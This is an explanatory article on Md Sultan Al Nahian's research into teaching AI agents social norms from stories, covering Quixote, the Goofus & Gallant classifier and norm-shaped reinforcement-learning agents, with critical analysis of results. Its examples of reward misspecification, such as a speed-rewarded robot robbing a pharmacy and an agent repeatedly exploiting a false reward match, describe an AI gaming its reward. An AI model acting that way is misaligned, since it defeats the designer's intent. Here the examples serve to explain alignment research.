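# Md Sultan Al Nahian's work on learning social norms from stories

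## What did Nahian inherit from the Quixote system?

Md Sultan Al Nahian is a computer scientist at Penn State Harrisburg. He works partly on value alignment, which means making an artificial agent pursue only goals and actions that are good for people. With Spencer Frazier, Brent Harrison and Mark Riedl, he trained language models on a children's comic strip to tell acceptable from unacceptable behaviour, then used the trained model to steer agents that learn by trial and error. The project built on Quixote, a system that Riedl and Harrison presented in 2016, when both were at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Quixote turns a set of stories about a task into rewards for an agent. Al Nahian's work keeps Quixote's central idea, that stories can teach a machine how people expect others to behave, but replaces most of its methods.

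Al Nahian earned his PhD in computer science at the University of Kentucky and stayed on as a postdoctoral scholar in its Institute for Biomedical Informatics. Harrison, who links the two projects, had moved to Kentucky by the time of the group's first joint paper in 2019. Al Nahian's research page lists his other field as biomedical language processing, in which software identifies medical entities and their relations in text and answers questions about the text.

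Al Nahian works on alignment because of a risk that he, Tasrin and colleagues describe in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025). They argue that people and autonomous systems have different priorities when they carry out a task, and that this difference could lead to unintended harm. Almost all his public statements on the subject are in co-authored papers and on his research page, so it is hard to separate his opinions from his colleagues'.

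### Alignment, norms and rewards

Riedl distinguishes strong value alignment, under which a robot cannot harm people intentionally or accidentally, from weak alignment, under which it shares people's values and acts in line with them. He thought the strong form nearly impossible and the weak form more reasonable, according to *Use of Machine Learning for Privacy Ethics*, the National Academies' record of a workshop session at which he spoke. Yet the abstract of Riedl and Harrison's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) sets the strong standard that successful alignment should ensure a general AI cannot hurt people, even unintentionally. Quixote comes nowhere near guaranteeing this, so it is fairer to judge it by the weak form.

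Even the weak form needs some account of what people value, and Al Nahian's group narrows the question to norms. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) call behaviour normative when it conforms to what a society expects and non-normative when it departs from that. In *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior*, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2021) add that such norms hold for a specific group of people. Calling an act non-normative therefore means only that a certain society would frown on it, and the society may be wrong.

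The expectations are hard to write down as rules because an open world contains endlessly many bad outcomes, as Frazier and colleagues note, and a capable agent can obey a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. Riedl made a related complaint at the workshop about Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid harm to humans but don't specify whether harm is physical, psychological or both.

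Quixote relies instead on reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state (where it stands, what it carries) and picks an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and the agent is trained to find the policy that collects the most reward over time. Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Towards Learning From Stories*, used Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the future reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. After each step it moves that estimate towards the reward it has just received plus the value of the best action now available. A discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count.

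A robot can learn harmful behavior from the reward its designer chooses. Georgia Tech's *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), the press release for Quixote, describes a robot whose job is to pick up a prescription as fast as possible. If the robot is rewarded only for speed, it learns to rob the pharmacy, because that is quicker than queueing and paying. The designer could add a penalty for theft, but would then need more penalties for jumping the queue, shoving the pharmacist, and anything else a decent customer wouldn't do. Seven years later, *Story Shaping* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2023), another project from Riedl's group, still described reward design as difficult when people care about how an agent gets its result.

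### Why stories?

One way around the problem is to let the agent watch people do the task properly. But a person usually has to perform the whole task inside the agent's environment, which takes time and requires knowing how that environment works. It is also awkward to demonstrate *not* doing something.

Riedl's alternative is for machines to learn values from stories, which people already use to pass on their customs. Riedl (2016) argues in *Computational Narrative Intelligence* that stories encode a culture's values even though they rarely state them. Some teach values on purpose, like the tale of George Washington confessing to chopping down the cherry tree. Others convey them in passing, because the protagonist eats at a restaurant or saves the world in ways that the culture recognises as right. A machine that understood enough stories could then recover these values without anyone having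 listed them, a process Riedl calls "machine enculturation". Stories are also practical to use because anyone can tell one without training, and they can include a character's thoughts, which a demonstration can't show.

All this is a hypothesis in the workshop paper's abstract, and Riedl himself describes some of the difficulties. People write for other people, so they leave out what everybody knows. A news report of a bank robbery contains the details that made that robbery unusual, and a program that read only such reports would never learn how an ordinary robbery goes. Authors also use metaphors, skip dull stretches and tell events out of order.

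Riedl and Harrison commissioned the stories. When asked for a simple, typical account of a trip to the bank, people include the dull details that stories usually leave out. In a 2016 Science Friday radio interview, *Storytelling Teaches Robots Right and Wrong*, Riedl said that people telling even very plain stories tend to describe what *should* happen. Their characters stand in line, stay polite and do not steal. When the host suggested that he was putting his own morals into the robot, Riedl replied that the values come from whoever the researchers choose to tell the stories.

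That reply is honest, but it leaves a gap in the argument. A story shows what characters do, but a reader must already know which of them to admire. Frazier and colleagues say only that protagonists "often" exemplify a society's virtues while antagonists regularly break its norms. The gap matters a great deal for a story about a robbery, though hardly at all for one about buying medicine, in which everyone behaves well.

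### From stories to rewards

Quixote takes its first stages from Scheherazade, an earlier program that builds an interactive story on any topic out of short narratives written by crowd workers. Li, Lee-Urban and Riedl introduced Scheherazade in *Toward Autonomous Crowd-Powered Creation of Interactive Narratives*. In *Story Generation with Crowdsourced Plot Graphs*, Li, Lee-Urban and colleagues (2013) used the same kind of narratives to generate new stories about situations for which nobody had programmed a model. Quixote uses their method to clean up its own input, since contributors forget steps, make mistakes and describe the same thing in different words.

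The program first groups sentences with similar meanings into clusters, each representing one event, and discards sentences that fit no cluster. It then compares the events two at a time. If the stories indicate that one must come before the other, it records a precedence relation; if the two never belong in the same story, it records a mutual exclusion. The result is a plot graph, a map of what can happen in the situation and in what order. Formally, it is a triple of events, precedence relations and mutual exclusions, sometimes with a list of optional events. In a precedence relation, the first event may come long before the second, with others in between.

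Next, the events have to meet the agent's world. The storytellers have never seen that world, so some of their events correspond to nothing the agent can do. In Harrison and Riedl (2016), in *Learning From Stories*, the paper that describes Quixote in full, the program turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that places words with similar uses close together, and adds up the vectors in a sentence. It does the same for the short label of each available action. The similarity between an event E, made up of n sentences, and an action A is the average

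sim(E, A) = (1/n) × Σ cos(e, A),

where the sum runs over the sentences e in the cluster and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. A pair above a chosen threshold counts as a match. Quixote deletes any event that matches no action.

It then lays out the remaining plots as a trajectory tree, in which each path from root to leaf is one acceptable story. Q-learning assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the next decision, but in a story, what should happen next may depend on something that happened long ago. Quixote therefore makes the agent's position in the tree part of its state. Otherwise, an agent that earned a reward for entering a building could go in and out forever, collecting the reward each time. When position is included, entering the building moves the agent to a new node, where different actions are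 rewarded. This makes the learning problem larger, because the number of states grows in proportion to the number of nodes.

The agent receives a positive reward for an action that moves it to a next event in the tree and loses a point for any other action. It can choose among the branches rather than reproduce a particular story, and it can work out steps that no storyteller mentioned, such as walking to the shop.

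### Pharmacy World

Harrison and Riedl tried the second half of this procedure in Pharmacy World, a simple grid with a house, a bank, a doctor's office, a clinic and a pharmacy. The agent has to bring home medicine. Strong drugs are better than weak ones, but the agent needs money and a prescription to buy them, and each medical examination has a one-in-four chance of ending without a prescription. The agent can also steal the money or the drugs, but it can get a prescription only from a doctor.

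The researchers drew the plot graph by hand, without crowd workers, covering events from leaving the house to going home. They also matched its events to the environment by hand. The graph generated 213 stories, which made a trajectory tree of 827 nodes. Each new event in the tree earned a base reward of 10 multiplied by the share of stories that contain it, so an event found in half the stories earned 5. All other states earned −1. Harrison and Riedl chose 10 because it worked, and say they know of no general way to set the base reward.

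The agent trained for 200,000 episodes, picking a random action 80% of the time at first and less often as training went on. It learned a policy with three possible courses, depending on the examinations, none of which involves stealing. If the first examination succeeds, the agent collects a prescription at the clinic, withdraws money from the bank, buys the strong drugs and goes home. If the first fails, it still goes to the bank and then tries the doctor's office. If both fail, which should happen about once in sixteen runs, it buys the weak drugs.

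All three courses lie inside the space of stories that the researchers had drawn, so the rewards worked as intended. The result is still modest. Harrison and Riedl report no comparison agent trained without the stories, so the idea that such an agent would steal is an inference, though a plausible one, from the number of steps involved. The trained agent also has no rule against theft, which earned no reward because no story contained it. In a comment reproduced in a forum post on the workshop paper, Riedl said that Quixote had not learned "do not steal" but "simply prefers to not steal" after following its stories.

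### Robbery World

The fuller test used real stories and automatic matching. Robbery World has three characters (John the robber, Sally the bank teller and the police) with 97 possible actions among them. A single policy controls all three. An episode ends when John gets away with the money, is arrested or is killed. Harrison and Riedl used 60 accounts of a typical bank robbery that Li and colleagues had collected from crowd workers. The accounts were in simple sentences with one verb each and no pronouns. Cleaning turned them into about 350,000 plots, most of which had the same events in a slightly different order.

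Here the researchers did train agents without stories. When they rewarded the agent only for reaching an ending, the police arrived at once and arrested John before he had taken anything. When they rewarded it for having John leave with the money, he walked in, opened the cash register himself, took the cash and left without dealing with anyone. Both solutions are efficient but unlike any robbery in the corpus.

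When the agent had stories and a person matched their events to its actions, it followed a plot from the corpus. Harrison and Riedl then automated the matching, using different thresholds. An action that advanced the plot earned twice its similarity score, and every other action earned −1. Training ran for 500,000 episodes.

| Similarity threshold | Plots left | Nodes in the tree | What the agent learned to do |
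|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 11 | A robbery from the corpus, but without the police |
| 0.7 | 52 | 117 | Nearly the same robbery as with matching by hand |
| 0.6 | 2,936 | 6,047 | A robbery in which John keeps showing Sally his gun |

A strict threshold discards most of the material. At 0.8, the program found no action to match the events involving the police, so it dropped them from the plots. At 0.7, it missed Sally taking money from the register and the police arriving, but the agent still worked out both steps because later events depended on them. The loosest threshold, 0.6, kept by far the most plots and produced the strangest behaviour. The program matched "John sees Sally" to an action, even though no action in the environment really corresponds to it. A false match at that level earns the agent at least 1.2 points for an action that would otherwise have lost it one, so the agent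 has an incentive to repeat it.

Harrison and Riedl count all of these policies as successes in one sense, since each is "consistent", meaning that the agent's best sequence of actions corresponds to a plot used in training. They concede that most people would find the behaviour at 0.6 unnatural. Consistency is a weak measure because it checks the agent against plots that the faulty matching has already altered, and at 0.8 there were only three such plots. The experiment does establish that the rewards pull the agent towards its stories, and that the quality of the result depends heavily on the intermediate language processing.

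### One corpus, one scenario

Quixote earns rewards for performing whatever event comes next in a story. The rule doesn't distinguish between protagonists and antagonists, although the Georgia Tech press release said that Quixote is rewarded for acting like the protagonist and not like the antagonist. In one of the training stories, John shows Sally his gun and demands the money, and an agent that does the same is working as designed. Because Quixote learns a sequence of events, it learns to buy medicine from stories about buying medicine and to rob a bank from stories about robbery. Any moral content it picks up depends on the choice of topic and storytellers.

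What Quixote learns for one task also does not carry over to others. The tree for the pharmacy contains nothing that would help an agent in a post office, even though waiting one's turn is expected in both. Each new task needs new stories, a new plot graph and another long round of training. Riedl accepted much of this at the time. In the press release, he called the technique best for robots with a limited purpose, and a primitive first step towards general moral reasoning. At the National Academies workshop, he described the need for curated sets of stories as a bottleneck and said that different cultures would need different agents.

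Frazier and colleagues, including Al Nahian, objected to Quixote mainly because its stories were commissioned and therefore still expensive. They wanted to use existing stories and to learn a general bias towards accepted behaviour that an agent could bring to a task before seeing any examples from it. This requires examples of both good and bad conduct, with some indication of which is which. Riedl had told Vice that "we don't have a large corpus of moral behavior and immoral behavior". Al Nahian and his colleagues found a small one in *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip in which one boy always behaves badly and the other always behaves well.

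## Can a program learn social norms from a children's comic strip?

Quixote learned one task at a time, but Al Nahian, Frazier, Harrison and Riedl now wanted a program that could take a description of almost any everyday act and decide whether people would accept it. *Goofus & Gallant* suited this aim because the strip covers hundreds of ordinary situations and the character's name shows which behaviour is good.

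The result was a normative classifier, a model that labels a sentence normative or non-normative. The group calls it the GG model in its papers. The December 2019 preprint lists Frazier as first author, while the version published in 2020 lists Al Nahian first and notes that the two contributed equally.

### The corpus

The strip has run since the 1940s and appears in Highlights, an American children's magazine. It shows two boys in the same situation, which Goofus handles badly and Gallant handles well. Frazier and colleagues collected 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, leaving out older ones because manners have changed. They replaced both names with pronouns, since a program could otherwise get every answer right by looking for "Goofus". Each Gallant sentence counts as normative and each Goofus sentence as non-normative, so nobody had to label them by hand.

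The corpus labels behaviour as good or bad, so a reader doesn't have to know already which characters to admire, as the argument for Quixote assumed. But the two labels leave no room for behaviour that is neither, which is most of what people do all day.

### Learning the comic

The researchers trained several models on half the sentences and tested them on the other half. The best was BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of general text. BERT turns each word into a vector that depends on the words around it, so "takes" gets one vector in "takes turns" and another in "takes the last cookie". It also computes a vector for the whole sentence, which a small final layer converts into a probability for each label. Training compares these probabilities with the comic's labels and adjusts the network to reduce the error.

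After six passes through the training sentences, BERT labelled 90.8% of unseen sentences correctly. XLNet, a similar model, reached 84.6%, and a network designed to detect positive or negative sentiment reached 75.4%. Without training on the comic, BERT was 61.4% accurate.

Twenty people who tried the same task scored 81.8%. BERT's higher score doesn't show that it is better at judging manners, because it was trained on nearly 700 examples of how this strip describes good and bad boys, and the participants were not. They were also told to consider whether a behaviour would be surprising in its context, whereas the comic's labels reflect what its writers thought improper. The published scores also suggest that people and models were tested on different samples, since about 62% of the sentences the people judged belonged to one class, compared with 51% for BERT.

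### Plotto and science fiction

A classifier that works only on *Goofus & Gallant* is of little use to an agent, so Frazier and colleagues tested theirs on two other sets of sentences. One came from *Plotto*, a 1928 handbook of plot ideas for fiction writers, and the other from fans' summaries of science-fiction series and films, including *Star Trek* and *Star Wars*. They first tested the classifier without further training, which is called zero-shot transfer.

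Neither source has a character like Gallant to supply the labels, so five American crowd workers judged each sentence, again with the question about surprise in mind. The researchers dropped a Plotto sentence if more than one worker dissented, and a science-fiction sentence if any did. That removed 345 of 900 Plotto sentences and 355 of 800 science-fiction sentences, about four in ten overall, so the tests cover only cases on which people largely agree.

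| Test material | Share of commonest class | BERT, comic only: accuracy | MCC | BERT, further training: accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Goofus & Gallant* | 51% | 90.8% | 0.818 | – | – |
| Plotto | 74% | 74.1% | 0.338 | 83.8% | 0.544 |
| Science fiction | 63% | 65.0% | 0.381 | 87.4% | 0.747 |

Frazier and colleagues do not list the share of sentences in each class, but it can be calculated from the precision, recall and error rate. Precision is the proportion of sentences the model put in the positive class that belong there, and recall is the proportion of that class it found. For BERT's zero-shot run on Plotto, these were 0.494 and 0.535. If p is the share of all sentences that are positive, the positive sentences BERT missed make up 0.465p of the total, and those it wrongly added make up 0.535p × (1/0.494 − 1), or 0.548p. These errors must add up to the 25.9% that BERT got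 wrong, so p is about 0.26. A program that put every sentence in the other class would have scored about 74%, the same as BERT.

Accuracy is thus the wrong measure here. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is better because it takes the sizes of the classes into account:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

T and F stand for true and false, and P and N for the positive or negative label that the model gave. A perfect classifier scores 1, and one that always gives the same answer scores 0 by convention. BERT's 0.338 on Plotto means that it did carry something over from the comic, but not much. XLNet transferred slightly better to science fiction, with an accuracy of 73.1% and an MCC of 0.427. (The MCC of 0.277 that the paper prints for the human participants must be a mistake, since their other scores imply about 0.65.)

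Further training on the new material helped a lot, but it's hard to tell how much the comic contributed. Frazier and colleagues did not report results for a BERT model trained on Plotto or science fiction alone. Such a model might have done just as well.

In their 2021 paper on agents, Al Nahian and colleagues overstate these results. They cite accuracies of 83% and 85% for zero-shot transfer, but the best zero-shot scores in the published 2020 tables are 74.1% and 73.1%. The cited numbers are much closer to those obtained after further training. The difference matters because the zero-shot version is the one meant to guide an agent.

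### From two labels to principles

A slide deck from the University of Kentucky, *Practical Value Alignment Using GPT-4o (and T5)*, lists the next problem as "Black and White Morality". A verdict of non-normative doesn't show why an action is wrong, such as whether a boy was rude or careless, so a designer trying to correct a bad verdict has little information to work with. The group therefore tried to predict the principle, meaning the specific norm an action upholds or violates, such as politeness or caution.

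Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2022) went back to human annotators for *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories*. Some annotators described each picture in plain sentences without guessing what the characters felt. Others, who did not know which boy was shown, wrote down the social principle at stake in their own words. The researchers removed comics where the annotators disagreed with the strip about whether the behaviour was acceptable, which left 772. They sorted the written answers into 13 principles.

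The model used DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Its input was the comic's text, a description of the picture and a flag for whether the action upheld or violated the principle. On 155 test comics, its top prediction was correct 32.3% of the time, and the correct principle was among its top three 52.9% of the time. Always answering "friendliness", the most common principle, would have scored about 17%. The model did best on caution (7 of 10), assistiveness (4 of 7) and cleanliness (11 of 21), but it identified only 2 of 21 cases of respect. Adding the picture itself lowered overall accuracy to 27.1%.

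People and models took different tests, which weakens Al Nahian and colleagues' conclusion that their models beat humans on every measure. People averaged just 13.9% at first choice, but they judged only 13 comics, one for each principle, with 25 rankings per comic. One badly chosen comic could therefore ruin the human score for a whole principle, and none of the 25 people made "cleanliness" their first choice for the comic meant to illustrate it. The model had also been trained on 617 examples of how the researchers sorted their answers. The human score does show that the categories overlap. A boy who helps his sister carry the groceries could be showing cooperation, assistiveness or friendliness. Merging the 13 principles into 8 raised the human average to 23.5% but the model's only to 34.8%.

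### GPT-4o as annotator

The group's 2025 paper on the corpus replaces this scheme. Al Nahian and colleagues started from a published list of 54 human values and cut it to 27 that fitted the comic. They first asked 150 crowd workers to choose the three most relevant principles for each of 400 comics. Agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Workers often chose different principles for the same action, and the researchers worried that a model would struggle to learn from such varied labels.

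The researchers then used GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI, to name the two most representative principles for each comic and explain each choice. The prompt contained a written description of the scene, the action, and a statement of whether the action followed or violated a norm, which the researchers based on the character's name. They repeated the request five times for every comic and kept the most frequent answers.

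Human reviewers then checked a random sample of 100 comics. They accepted at least one of the two principles in 93% of cases and both in 61%. These figures measure something easier than the kappa of 0.54 does. The reviewers saw GPT-4o's proposals and could accept, reject or choose between them, while the crowd workers had to pick from the full list. When several principles fit an action, a reviewer can accept one they would never have chosen themselves.

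A BERT classifier trained on the new labels matched GPT-4o's first principle 52.9% of the time and either of its two principles 74.8% of the time. On the stricter measure, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 19.2%. F1 is probably lower than accuracy because the model handles a few common principles well and most of the rare ones badly, and an F1 averaged over the principles weights them equally. Leaving out the scene description raised strict accuracy from 52.3% to 52.9%. Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that the longer descriptions distracted the model, but the difference appears to be a single comic.

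### Do pictures help?

The same paper returns to the two-label task with pictures. On the 819 panels with usable images, the best text-only model scored 72.9%, the best image-only model 72.3%, and a model using both 76.8%. The paper lists a test set of 164 panels, but the percentages fit one of 155, in which case the gain over text alone is six panels. That is encouraging but too few to show that pictures help, especially since they made principle prediction worse in 2022.

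On the full set of 1,387 sentences, BERT reached 94.05%, up from 90.8% in the original experiment. The researchers had changed the split, so the model trained on 832 sentences instead of about 690.

This 94% is hard to reconcile with the 73% that a text-only model scored on the panels with images. Those panels supply about 59% of all the sentences. If the test set contains a similar proportion, a model that got all the other sentences right would still need to get about 90% of these right to reach 94% overall. It would also have fewer sentences from those panels to train on than the model that scored 73%. Al Nahian and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy.

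Neither paper mentions keeping the two halves of a strip together when dividing the corpus. A random split would often put Goofus's half in the training set and Gallant's in the test set. The model would then have seen many of the test situations in training, so a high score would be weaker evidence that it can judge new ones. The overlap would not simply reveal the answers, because the two halves have opposite labels, and it could even mislead the model.

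### Is the classifier shallow?

The classifier is doing something other than counting pleasant words as good behaviour and unpleasant ones as bad. Al Nahian and colleagues ran a ready-made sentiment model on the comic, and it scored 62.5%. *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2020) compared the classifier's labels with those from a sentiment word list on 600 science-fiction and machine-written sentences, and the two agreed on 53%. These tests don't rule out other shortcuts, such as relying on phrases that the strip's writers like to use for Gallant. That is a reasonable worry, given the classifier's steep drop in performance on Plotto and science fiction.

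A second problem is that the classifier receives one sentence at a time, and Frazier and colleagues acknowledge that whether an act is appropriate may depend on what came before. Running out of a shop, for example, is fine unless you have just stolen something. Some sentences also describe both a good act and a bad one. In one panel, a boy says, "I think I broke your camera, Dad. I'm sorry". Breaking the camera is bad and owning up is good, but the classifier has only two labels and can't assign both. The 2025 paper gives this sentence as an example of a difficult case for the model.

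The most serious weakness, in my reading of the evidence above a mere lack of context, is how the classifier treats neutral behaviour.

Peng and colleagues, including Frazier and Riedl, found that the Goofus and Gallant classifier "did not transfer well" to ROCStories, a collection of five-sentence stories about everyday events such as going for a jog. Although these stories seem much closer to the comic than a battle between spaceships does, most of their events are neither good nor bad, and a classifier trained only on Goofus and Gallant must still label each one as good or bad. They had to collect new labels and train a separate model.

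The scores in the 2021 paper on agents show the same thing on a small scale. They cover 36 actions in three text-based games, with each action's score averaged over several wordings. The classifier rated only five actions as more non-normative than normative: beating an informant, and going north, south, east and west. It rated annoying teammates, making fun of others and shooting robbers as more normative than non-normative.

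### What does the small model add?

Once GPT-4o supplies the principles, a small classifier trained on them mainly imitates GPT-4o at lower cost. The classifier might not be needed for the simpler question of what is acceptable. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked general-purpose models to predict how appropriate Americans would find 555 combinations of behaviour and situation, such as laughing at a job interview. GPT-4.5 came closer to the average rating than any of the 555 human participants did. Three later models beat between 96% and 98.7% of the participants.

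The comparison somewhat favours the models, because they had to predict an average while each person gave their own rating. The models also made some odd mistakes. For example, GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.7 out of 9, while people rated it 6.4. Still, without special training on the task, the models rated behaviours in specific situations and on a scale with intermediate values, neither of which the comic-trained classifier can do. Al Nahian's group has not published a direct comparison on *Goofus & Gallant*, since it told GPT-4o in the prompt whether each action was acceptable.

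The obvious argument for the small model is that it costs less to run. In a different field, *Do LLMs Surpass Encoders for Biomedical NER?* (Obeidat, Al Nahian and Kavuluru, 2025) compared BERT-type models with larger language models at finding the names of drugs, genes and diseases in text. The larger models were usually more accurate, but cost ten to a hundred times more to run. That difference would matter for an agent that checks every possible action at every step in a world where descriptions keep changing. It would hardly matter in the 2021 games, because they contain only about a hundred distinct action descriptions, and a large model could score them all once in advance.

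The other advantage of the two-label judgements is that they come from a known source, a magazine whose writers meant to teach children how to behave. Anyone who doubts a label can look up the strip. The GPT-4o principles can be checked only against the model's own explanations and a sample of human approvals.

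## Does a norm classifier make an agent behave better?

The group had always meant the classifier to guide agents, but only speculated in its first paper that this would work. In 2021 Al Nahian and colleagues tested the idea in three small text-based games, using the comic-trained classifier as a normative prior, their name for a built-in bias towards accepted behaviour. The prior changed what agents did, usually in the direction the researchers wanted. It is much less clear that this happened because the classifier could tell good actions from bad ones.

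The designer rewards the agent only for task performance, for example with a point for every form a post-office robot stamps, and the classifier provides the signal for following social norms.

### Three ways to use the scores

The agents use a standard design with two neural networks, an actor and a critic. The actor gives every available action a preference score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The critic estimates how much reward will follow, and training raises the scores of actions that lead to more reward than the critic estimated.

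The classifier reads a one-sentence description of an action and produces two raw scores, N for normative and U for non-normative. Either can be positive or negative. Al Nahian and colleagues tested three rules for using them:

- GG-pos: reward = task reward × N
- GG-mix: reward = task reward × (N − U)
- GG-shaped: preference score = actor's score × (N − U), with the task reward unchanged

GG-shaped is a form of policy shaping, which uses a second source of advice to adjust an agent's preferences among actions rather than its reward. Earlier forms of policy shaping took this advice from people.

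The first two rules, GG-pos and GG-mix, multiply the task reward by a normative one, so an action with no task reward gets zero however kind or cruel it is. These rules can change which of two rewarded routes an agent takes, but they give it no direct reason to help a stranger when the task doesn't reward helping. The paper may not describe its code exactly, since the abstract refers to a task reward "plus" a normative one, while the printed equations multiply them.

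Policy shaping avoids that problem but has another. The paper contains no worked example, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose an agent can shoot a robber or persuade him to surrender, and the classifier's difference N − U is 0.5 for shooting and 1.5 for persuading.

| | Score for shooting | Score for persuading | Chance of shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor's scores, first case | 2 | 1 | 73% |
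| After shaping | 1 | 1.5 | 38% |
| Actor's scores, second case | −1 | −2 | 73% |
| After shaping | −0.5 | −3 | 92% |

Softmax depends only on the gap between scores, so both cases start from the same policy. The classifier's output works as intended in the first case, but in the second the same output makes shooting more likely, because multiplying a negative score by a larger number lowers it further. If the classifier difference is also negative, the sign flips. An action with a preference of −2 and a classifier difference of −1 ends up with a preference of +2, so the agent now favours an action that both the actor and the classifier scored negatively.

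A network might learn to keep its scores positive, but the rule doesn't require it. Al Nahian and colleagues also suggest that a designer could control how far GG-shaped pursues normative actions by scaling the classifier's output. Under the printed rule, doubling that output doubles every preference score. This makes the agent more likely to choose the action it already favors, but doesn't give norms more weight against the task. The chance of shooting would fall from 38% to 27% in the first case and rise from 92% to 99% in the second.

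### The playground, the robbery and the post office

Al Nahian and colleagues built the games in TextWorld, a toolkit for text adventures. The agent recognised its situation from the room's name and the people and objects there, then chose from a list of permitted actions, so it didn't have to understand the prose.

In Playground World, the agent is a member of a sports team who must collect its gear, put it on, attend a team meeting and go out to play. It can also help or annoy its teammates, but the task requires neither. In Superhero World, the agent must find out about a bank robbery and stop it. It can beat the informant and shoot the robber, or do the informant a favour, ask about the robbery and talk the robber into surrendering. The researchers made the violent route shorter, so an agent trained only on the task should take it. In Clerk World, the agent works in a post office with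 ten forms scattered around. It earns a small reward for each form it stamps and a larger one for finishing, but each time it helps or questions a customer or colleague, it loses the chance of reward on one form.

For each game, the researchers trained each type of agent five times and averaged the results. They also trained a baseline agent on task reward alone. Training lasted 4,000 episodes in Playground, 2,500 in Superhero and 1,000 in Clerk.

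Every agent reached the maximum task reward in Playground and Superhero. In Playground, about 40% of the actions that GG-pos and GG-shaped took were normative, whereas the baseline learned not to take such actions. In Superhero, the baseline favoured the violent shortcut, while GG-pos and GG-mix almost always took the longer peaceful route. GG-shaped tended to take the peaceful route, but not consistently.

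The ranking reversed in Clerk World. GG-pos and GG-mix hardly ever helped anyone. Al Nahian and colleagues think the normative reward was too small to make up for the forms lost by helping, but if the agents followed the printed equations, help that earned no task reward earned no normative reward either. Only GG-shaped helped people regularly, and its task score was about 40% of the best the researchers observed.

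That seems to result from the agent acting more kindly, though some of it may result from a bad classifier. The agent has to walk around to find forms, and under GG-shaped the classifier's poor ratings for going north, south, east and west interfere directly with the agent's preferences for moving. Al Nahian and colleagues note that the drop in task reward late in training did not come from more normative actions. They did not report a control agent given random numbers in place of the classifier's scores, which would have shown how much of the change was related to norms.

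Their measure of success is also generous. They counted every action on the shortest route to the goal as task-oriented, and every other permitted action that did not cause the task to fail as normative. Taken literally, this definition makes looking around, dropping things and annoying a teammate normative. The Superhero result is easier to interpret because they compared normative with non-normative actions directly. In the abstract, they describe the resulting policies as "perceived as being more normative", but no outside observers rated the agents' behaviour.

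### Which actions did the classifier prefer?

The classifier's scores for the game actions look even odder in pairs. Each difference below is an action's average normative score minus its average non-normative one:

| Better behaviour | Difference | Worse behaviour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help teammates | 0.163 | Annoy teammates | 0.127 |
| Pay attention | 0.123 | Ignore the meeting | 0.130 |
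| Join the meeting | 0.090 | Avoid the meeting | 0.148 |
| Ask the informant | 0.039 | Beat the informant | −0.024 |
| Persuade the robber to surrender | 0.015 | Shoot the robbers | 0.035 |

The classifier scored the better action higher in only two of these five pairs. Its highest score across all three games, 0.167, was for taking off one's sports gear. The table uses normalised scores and the agents used raw ones, so the sizes of these differences don't apply directly to the agents. Still, it is hard to see how a classifier that scores avoiding a meeting above joining it could have taught an agent to be a good teammate.

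The differences in the table fit only half of the Superhero result. Beating the informant has a negative difference, so GG-mix would turn a reward for it into a loss. In the second half of the game, shooting has a slightly higher difference than persuasion, which doesn't fit the result.

The scores depend heavily on who described the action. Al Nahian and colleagues worried that they might make the good actions sound good if they wrote the descriptions themselves, so they asked 50 crowd workers to describe how someone in the character's role would carry out each action. For a shopper eating a carrot in a grocery aisle, the paper's sample answer is "He ate the carrot but it was gross." The researchers kept three descriptions of each action, and the game picked one at random whenever the agent acted, so the same action in the same room could receive a different score each time.

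They tested how this affected the agent by training GG-mix on one set of descriptions at a time. Only the wording changed between sets, while the game, its rewards and the possible actions stayed the same. In Superhero World, the agent strongly preferred the peaceful actions with two of the sets. With the third, the classifier got some of the descriptions the wrong way round, and the agent learned a mixture of peaceful and violent behaviour.

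### A sentence about an act

Noisy data is only part of the problem. Even a classifier that judged sentences perfectly would not have access to the act or its consequences. The classifier scores a sentence that someone wrote before the agent did anything, and the sentence stays the same whether the customer needed help or was trying to leave. It would give the same score to shooting an armed robber who is about to kill someone and shooting one who has put down his gun if both acts had the same description.

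Al Nahian and colleagues answer part of the objection. They attribute the sensitivity to wording to their use of crowd workers, which was meant to avoid bias, and say it shows that people can describe acceptable behaviour in ways that make it sound unacceptable. They also argue that their method does not depend on this classifier, so anyone could substitute a better one or one that reflects another society's norms. That is a fair reply about the classifier's mistakes, but a better classifier would still need an accurate description of what the agent had done. They warn against using models in real settings when researchers have assessed them only in such games, and point out that reversing the classifier's output would train an agent to break norms.

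The gap matters less when an agent's behaviour is text. In 2020, Peng and colleagues used classifiers of this kind to fine-tune GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. GPT-2 continued a sentence, and training applied a larger penalty if the classifier labelled the continuation non-normative. Crowd workers judged the model's output from before and after fine-tuning. The share of sentences they judged non-normative fell from 73% to 53% for plots in the style of *Plotto*, from 27% to 18% for science fiction, and from 58% to 23% for everyday stories. The relative reductions were 27%, 31% and 61%.

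The largest improvement came from the separate classifier for everyday stories, which was not trained on *Goofus & Gallant*. The other two came from the comic-trained model after further training on sentences from each genre. People confirmed the improvement in all three cases, a kind of evidence that the experiment with game-playing agents lacks.

### Better games and better rules

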